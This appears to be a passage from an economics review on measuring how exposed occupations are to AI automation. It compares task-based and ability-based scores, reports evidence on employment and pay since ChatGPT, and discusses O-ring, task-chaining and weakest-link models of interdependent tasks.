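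Five measures of task content, of the kind that Acemoglu and Autor used, explained 6.3 percent of the variation. Three skill measures explained 2.0 percent, and a set of ten measures covering both skills and tasks explained 10.8 percent. A longer list always explains more, but the set of ten still explains more after a standard correction for the number of variables, at about 9.4 percent compared with 5.6 percent for the five task measures. Because the ten include task measures, this doesn't show that skills explain more than tasks. Both sets leave about nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

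Borri and colleagues also put the Felten, Eloundou and Webb scores into one regression. Occupations with higher Eloundou scores tended to have a more positive market exposure (a coefficient of 0.13), and those with higher Felten scores a more negative one (−0.15). These opposite signs are weak evidence that tasks and abilities disagree, because the two scores are so closely related that the regression can only use the small part in which they differ. The three scores together also explained just 1.2 percent of the variation.

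The outcome is also a very indirect measure of automatability. Much of the value assigned to hospital clerks comes from the share prices of health companies, whatever work the clerks do. And investors may expect AI to raise a firm's profits either by replacing staff or by making them more productive.

### Who uses AI at work?

The fairest comparison so far is against workers' reported use of AI. Dominski and colleagues took the share of workers in each of 141 occupations who said in a survey that they used generative AI at work. This share ranged from 5 to 87 percent. Its correlation was 0.73 with the Eloundou score and 0.70 with the 2023 version of the Felten index, which counts only language modeling. With so few occupations, each correlation has a sampling error of roughly 0.04, so the difference means very little.

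Both of these scores are about language models and date from the same year. When the technology and date are similar, starting from tasks or from abilities seems to make little difference, at least for predicting who uses AI. Evidence from Britain also suggests that the technology matters more than the choice between tasks and abilities. Henseke and colleagues used their index to predict who uses AI at work. Adding older automation scores to the regression changed the index's coefficient only from 0.226 to 0.220. Adding other scores for generative AI reduced it to 0.160, because those scores contained some of the same information.

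### Employment, hours and pay since ChatGPT

Most recent studies of jobs use only task-based scores. Dominski and colleagues split O*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had three language models rate their exposure to four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to the agents of 2026. Average exposure rose from about 12 to 45 out of 100. The researchers then used the government's monthly labor force survey to test whether occupations whose exposure rose more had fared differently from others with similar workforces between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. The table gives the difference associated with a rise in exposure one standard deviation larger, or about 12 points.

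| Outcome | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −1.9% | 1.5 |
| Unemployment rate | +0.16 percentage points | 0.12 |
| Share working part-time | −0.74 percentage points | 0.25 |
| Weekly hours | +0.20 hours | 0.09 |
| Hourly pay | +1.9% | 0.8 |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance, although the estimate for employment is also consistent with a fall of nearly 5 percent. The other three are larger than chance would normally produce, but they mostly reflect who holds the jobs. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent per standard deviation, while college graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, so employers probably hired fewer young workers rather than laying them off. The same comparisons for 2017 to 2022 show no such pattern.

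These results depend on the period and the method. In an earlier paper that Lund and colleagues describe, Dominski and Lee compared the months around the start of 2023 with those around the start of 2025. They found that a 10-point difference in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points, far more than the later study found. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to government records and ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 1 percent.

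Pay is especially hard to compare over these years. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that the Census Bureau changed how it records very high earnings in April 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The change raised the recorded pay of top earners, who make up 11.5 percent of observations in highly exposed occupations and 0.7 percent elsewhere. Researchers who don't adjust for the change could mistake this increase for an effect of AI.

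Remote work is another complication. Steele and Cruz report a study by Lambert and Schindler that found a correlation of 0.7 between whether a job can be done from home and whether generative AI can do it. Lambert and Schindler think remote work explains the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI does. When Dominski and colleagues allowed for remote work, at least half of the decline among young workers remained.

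This evidence can't be used to choose between task-based and skill-based scores, because a score built from abilities would have put mostly the same occupations at the top. It does show that a high task-based score predicts job losses poorly. Computer programmers had the largest rise in exposure of any occupation, 65 points, and software developers had a rise nearly as large. Yet technical occupations contributed little to the decline in young workers, which came mostly from office support and customer service.

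## Is the share of automatable tasks enough to judge an occupation?

A researcher who rates tasks instead of skills still has to combine the ratings into one number. Most researchers take a weighted average, which assumes that automating one task has no effect on the others. In many jobs the tasks depend on each other, so the average can mislead even if every rating is correct.

### Tasks that are hard to split

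In 2013 Autor conjectured that many middle-skill jobs would survive because firms could not split the work between machines and people without making the service much worse. His example was technical support for software. A computer can look up known faults in a database, leaving the technician to chat politely with the caller and read out the answer. If a company organizes the work this way, nobody on the phone can solve a problem that isn't in the database. Callers do better with someone who understands the software and can also work out what they are trying to do.

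Autor expected the surviving jobs to combine technical tasks with ones that need flexibility or dealing with people, as electricians' and radiology technicians' jobs do. But he also knew of jobs whose tasks had been separated. Stockbrokers had lost much of their routine technical work, and nurse practitioners had taken over some diagnosing and prescribing from physicians. When airlines introduced check-in kiosks, agents kept the task of rebooking stranded passengers. Whether a job's tasks can be separated therefore varies from case to case, but averaging task ratings means assuming that they always can be.

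In a passage that Lund and colleagues quote, Eloundou and colleagues say it is unclear whether occupations can be entirely broken down into tasks. They add that if the breakdown does not represent how people actually work, their analysis, which relies on task ratings, "would largely be invalidated."

### When task qualities multiply

Kremer's 1993 paper *The O-Ring Theory* models production as a series of interdependent tasks. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It defines a worker's quality at a task as the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker does that task. These qualities multiply, so a product that goes through ten tasks, each at a quality of 0.95, is expected to keep about 60 percent of its maximum value.

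Kremer gave each task its own worker. In 2026 Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, instead gave one worker several tasks and a fixed amount of time to divide among them. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model for a job with *n* tasks:

$$Q = \prod_{s=1}^{n} q_s, \qquad q_s = a\,h_s, \qquad \sum_{s} h_s = h$$

*Q* is output, *q_s* is the quality of task *s*, *h_s* is the time the worker spends on it, and *a* is the worker's productivity. The worker does best by dividing the time equally, which gives every task a quality of *ah/n*. If machines of quality θ take over *k* tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the rest, and output becomes

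$$Q_k = \theta^k \left(\frac{a h}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose a job has four tasks, and *a* and *h* both equal 1, so that quality equals time spent. Without machines, the worker spends a quarter of their time on each task, and output is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. If machines do two of the tasks at a quality of 1/4, as well as the worker did them, the worker can spend half their time on each of the other two. Output is then 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/64.

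Output is four times as high, and the worker is as busy as before. Averaging across tasks would give the job an exposure score of 50 percent, which many readers would take to mean that half the job is about to disappear. Gans and Goldfarb call the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks the "focus" mechanism. It can raise output even when the machines are worse than the worker. In this example, their quality only has to be above 1/8, half of what the worker managed before automation.

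The gain depends on how many tasks the machines take over:

| Tasks done by machines | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output | Output relative to no machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/108 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/64 | 4 |
| 4 | None | 1/256 | 1 |

Automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so a firm can't judge the tasks one at a time. Suppose that renting a machine for one task costs 1.4 times the original output. One machine adds 1.37 times the original output, which is less than its rent, but two machines add 3 times and cost 2.8. The firm should automate two tasks or none. A third machine adds nothing because it does its task half as well as the worker did, which cancels the gain from the worker doing the last task twice as well.

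Replacing the worker altogether cuts output by three quarters at this level of machine quality. If machines already do three of the tasks, giving them the fourth as well reduces output by θ³(1 − θ) of its original level. If the original output is 256 units, this loss is 3 units when θ is 1/4, 27 when θ is 3/4, about 19 when θ is 0.9, and 0 when θ is 1. As machines improve, the worker therefore becomes more valuable at first, but that value then falls quickly to zero. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, likewise expects better automation to raise the value of the remaining human work as long as a person is still necessary, and thinks wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible option.

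The fourfold gain is an illustration, not an estimate for any real job, and it assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. But a bookkeeper who spends twice as long calculating the interest on a loan will get the same answer. If extra time adds nothing to the remaining tasks, the firm can get the same output from fewer hours of work, as someone who looked only at the average would have expected.

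Even when workers become more productive, the number of jobs depends on how much customers buy. Imas imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker can then make ten, but customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the price falls and brings in enough new customers, the firm hires more workers. Employment rises if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by more than 1 percent, and falls if it is below 1.

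Imas also argues that firms have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks. Spending $10 million to automate a worker's only remaining task saves the whole wage, but if the worker has twenty tasks left, the firm must still pay someone to do the other nineteen. Long-haul truck drivers may therefore be at greater risk than management consultants, even if consultants have higher exposure scores, because most of a driver's job is moving the truck safely. This seems right about trucking, but the number of tasks in a job depends on how they are defined, and driving could count as one task or a dozen.

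### Bottleneck tasks and bottleneck skills

The tasks left to people can limit a job's whole output. Such a bottleneck task differs from a bottleneck skill, a skill machines can't replicate, although the two often occur together.

Suppose software prepares a firm's monthly accounts in minutes, but a busy manager takes two days to approve them. Approval is a bottleneck task, even if the software has every skill needed to check the figures. Suppose the bookkeeper also opens the mail, which requires dexterity that the firm's machines lack. Dexterity is then a bottleneck skill, but opening the mail is not a bottleneck task if it takes ten minutes and never delays the accounts. A veto score would still be 0 because the machines can't open the mail.

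The bottleneck can also move from one task to another without any change in workers' skills or in what machines can do. If the manager starts approving accounts the same day, late invoices from suppliers may become the new bottleneck.

The order of a job's steps also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several neighboring steps as an unbroken chain. If AI can do three of a job's six steps, and a person must check the work each time AI hands it back, three consecutive steps need only one check. Three steps that alternate with human steps need three checks, and the firm may decide not to use AI at all. The share of automatable steps is 50 percent either way. A firm may even give AI a step that a person does better, because the step lies between two that AI does well. Demirer and colleagues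 conclude that comparative advantage, which determines who does what in Acemoglu and Autor's model, can fail in such cases.

### Which tasks do the machines take?

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to do a great deal of routine work that computers have since taken over. A standard task model would lead us to expect much the same fate for both occupations. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, found the opposite:

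| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks went from earning 9 percent less than inventory clerks to earning 46 percent more, while the number of accounting clerk jobs fell by nearly a third. Pay is adjusted for inflation. The employment figures come from census data, so they aren't directly comparable with O*NET's 2024 figure of 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks.

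Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the kinds of tasks that computers took over from each group. Accounting clerks no longer did simple bookkeeping but still handled the problems and decisions that need training. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks, such as flagging goods priced below the government's support price, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing goods. More people could do that work, so employment grew and pay fell.

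The argument needs two assumptions. One is that anyone who can do a difficult task can also do every easier one. The other is that each worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't, which is a stricter version of Autor's conjecture about jobs that can't be split. Autor and Thompson give the example of expense claims, which take no expertise to file. Professionals still file their own because only the traveler knows what the money was for.

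To test the idea, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in each task from the words used to describe it. They treated a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and its subject is fairly predictable when it appears, as with many terms from engineering or masonry. They then compared the government's descriptions of occupations in 1977 and 2018. Because the wording had changed, they used a language-processing method that converts each description into coordinates, with similar meanings close together. They counted a task from 1977 as removed if it had no close match in the 2018 list, and a task from 2018 as added if it had no close match in the 1977 list. They then tested whether these changes predicted wages and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

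| Change in the occupation | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining work needs more expertise | Rise | Fall |
| Remaining work needs less expertise | Fall | Rise |
| Occupation gains tasks | Rise | Rise |
| Occupation loses tasks | No decline | Fall |

All of these changes are relative to other occupations. The last two rows give some support to counting tasks, since occupations that lost tasks shrank. But changes in the number of tasks were only weakly related to changes in expertise, so a score based on the number of tasks would capture almost none of the changes in expertise and would be a bad guide to pay.

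The word-based measure can miss expertise that a job description puts in everyday words. Calming an angry supplier, for example, may take years of practice. Still, Autor and Thompson found that the measure predicts which occupations pay more, so it captures something employers value. They also concede that accounting clerks may have lost jobs simply because each clerk became so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

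Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Klein Teeselink and Carey in which automation predicted stagnant wages and job losses only where it lowered the expertise required. Autor and Thompson would expect the stagnant wages but not the job losses. Perhaps employers cut jobs quickly, while less expert workers take years to move into an occupation that has become easier to enter.

### Who gains within an occupation?

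Autor and Thompson rank all workers on one scale of expertise. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (2025), Lukas Freund and Lukas Mann instead give each worker a separate skill level for each task. Two people in the same occupation can then fare quite differently when machines take over the same task.

Two clerks may each spend half their time on the ledger and half on the phone with suppliers. One produces 1.2 units an hour on the ledger and 0.8 on the phone, and the other does the reverse, so both average 1.0 and earn the same. If software takes over the ledger and both clerks spend all their time on the phone, the first will produce 0.8 units an hour and the second 1.2. Yet both clerks have the same exposure score, 50 percent, and the same skill ratings, because the score and ratings describe the occupation rather than the individual worker.

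Freund and Mann estimated how such skills are distributed among workers and used their model to predict the effects of language models. In highly exposed occupations such as office and administrative work, people who specialize in processing information tend to leave and lose income. People who are better at dealing with customers and coordinating tend to stay and gain, because those tasks become a larger part of the job. These are results from a model, not observed changes in pay, but they show why high exposure need not mean lower wages for workers who are good at the tasks that remain.

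In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) let workers choose whether to do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. A mediocre machine is useful mainly to people who are worse at the task than it is. In many of the cases they study, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves. The result depends on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at others, and on how good the machine is compared with the workers.

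Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) describes a radiologist who used to read images and advise other physicians. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could have the radiologist keep advising colleagues and also oversee the AI, or it could hire a specialist for the oversight. Gans finds that, if the price of expertise stays the same, wages follow changes in the most expert task in a job. A firm may also keep a senior job intact and eliminate the junior job that used to include the automated task. An automation score for either occupation takes its current set of tasks as given.

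### Weakest-link scores

Two research teams tried in 2026 to allow for interdependence in the score itself. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models rate each of O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities for how well AI could do it and how much harm a failure could cause. They combined the two ratings into a value between 0 and 1. If failure could injure or kill someone, the value is 0 however capable the AI is, and if it could lead to serious litigation, the value is at most 0.3. A task then gets the value of its least automatable activity, and an occupation gets an average of its tasks weighted by importance:

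$$A_t = \min_{d \in t} A_d, \qquad \text{OAI}_k = \sum_{t \in k} w_t A_t$$

Gao and Huang argue that a task's score should be the lowest score among its activities. Their example is a task with five activities, four of which AI can do safely and one that could be fatal if left to AI. The average score is 0.8, but the task still needs a person, so they score it 0.

Only 41 of 923 occupations (4.4 percent) scored 0.6 or more, and just over half scored below 0.3. Data scientists scored highest at 0.71, followed by editors at 0.70. The same score can have different causes. Dishwashers and oral surgeons both scored 0, probably because language models can't physically wash dishes and because a surgeon's mistakes can be fatal. The risk rating also mixes automatability with adoption.

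Gao and Huang cite Kremer, but they take a minimum where he multiplies. In the four-task example, multiplying task qualities of 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 gives four times the original output. The lowest quality is still 1/4, so under a strict weakest-link rule the worker's extra time on the other two tasks would add nothing to output. Gao and Huang also apply the minimum only within tasks, so an occupation with nine fully automatable tasks and one essential task that can't be automated, all equally important, would score 0.9.

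Even within tasks, using the minimum instead of the average seldom changes the score. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, count 23,850 pairings of tasks and activities for 18,796 tasks in the same release of O*NET. So at least 73 percent of tasks have only one activity, and for those the minimum and the average are identical. The risk penalty probably accounts for most of the difference between Gao and Huang's results and ordinary exposure scores.

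Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga use three ratings of their own: how much reasoning an activity demands, how much physical interaction it involves, and how far laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. The highest of these barriers determines whether AI can help. "Diagnose and repair heating systems," for example, splits into diagnosis, which takes difficult reasoning but no physical work, and repair, which takes physical work but little reasoning. They estimate that 40.2 percent of labor time in the American economy faces no serious barrier, and that professional standards, regulation or the need for a morally responsible person block another 19.6 percent. Rating the barriers separately shows which one limits AI. But they too add up labor time as if the parts of a job were independent.

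In these scores, "bottleneck" can also mean the part of a task that takes up most of the worker's time, which is how Mouchel and colleagues use it. In the monthly accounts example, that might be entering the figures, even though the manager's approval causes the delay.

### The case for simple averages

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the weakest-link scores, but averages have some advantages, including that they tolerate mistakes. Suppose machines can do all five activities in a task, and a rater wrongly marks each activity as impossible 10 percent of the time. The average rating will be about 0.9, but the minimum will be 0 for 41 percent of such tasks if the mistakes are independent. This is a serious drawback of using the minimum, since language models disagree widely about exposure. Gao and Huang themselves use a plain average of the Eloundou ratings alongside their own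 index in a companion study, *The atomic structure of work* (2026).

Steele and Cruz recalculated the 2018 scores for suitability for machine learning, first weighting tasks by importance and then weighting them equally. They chose equal weights because the two sets of occupation scores had a correlation of 0.986. This is a good reason not to worry much about importance ratings, but it doesn't help us choose between the average and the minimum of an occupation's task scores, because both sets were averages.

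Weighting tasks by working time can matter more. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) estimates that only about 4 percent of a forest and conservation worker's time is exposed to AI, because the exposed tasks, such as keeping tallies of trees, take much less of the day than operating bulldozers and cutting trees. Time weights make the average describe the working day better, but they can't show whether the rest of the work depends on the tallies.

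Gans defends exposure scores as a way to find jobs that deserve a closer look. He wants researchers to turn them into forecasts by recording how workers divide their time before and after a firm adopts AI, and by measuring the quality of the tasks they still do. These data could show whether a bookkeeper who no longer reconciles accounts spends the extra hours on suppliers, and whether the suppliers get better service.
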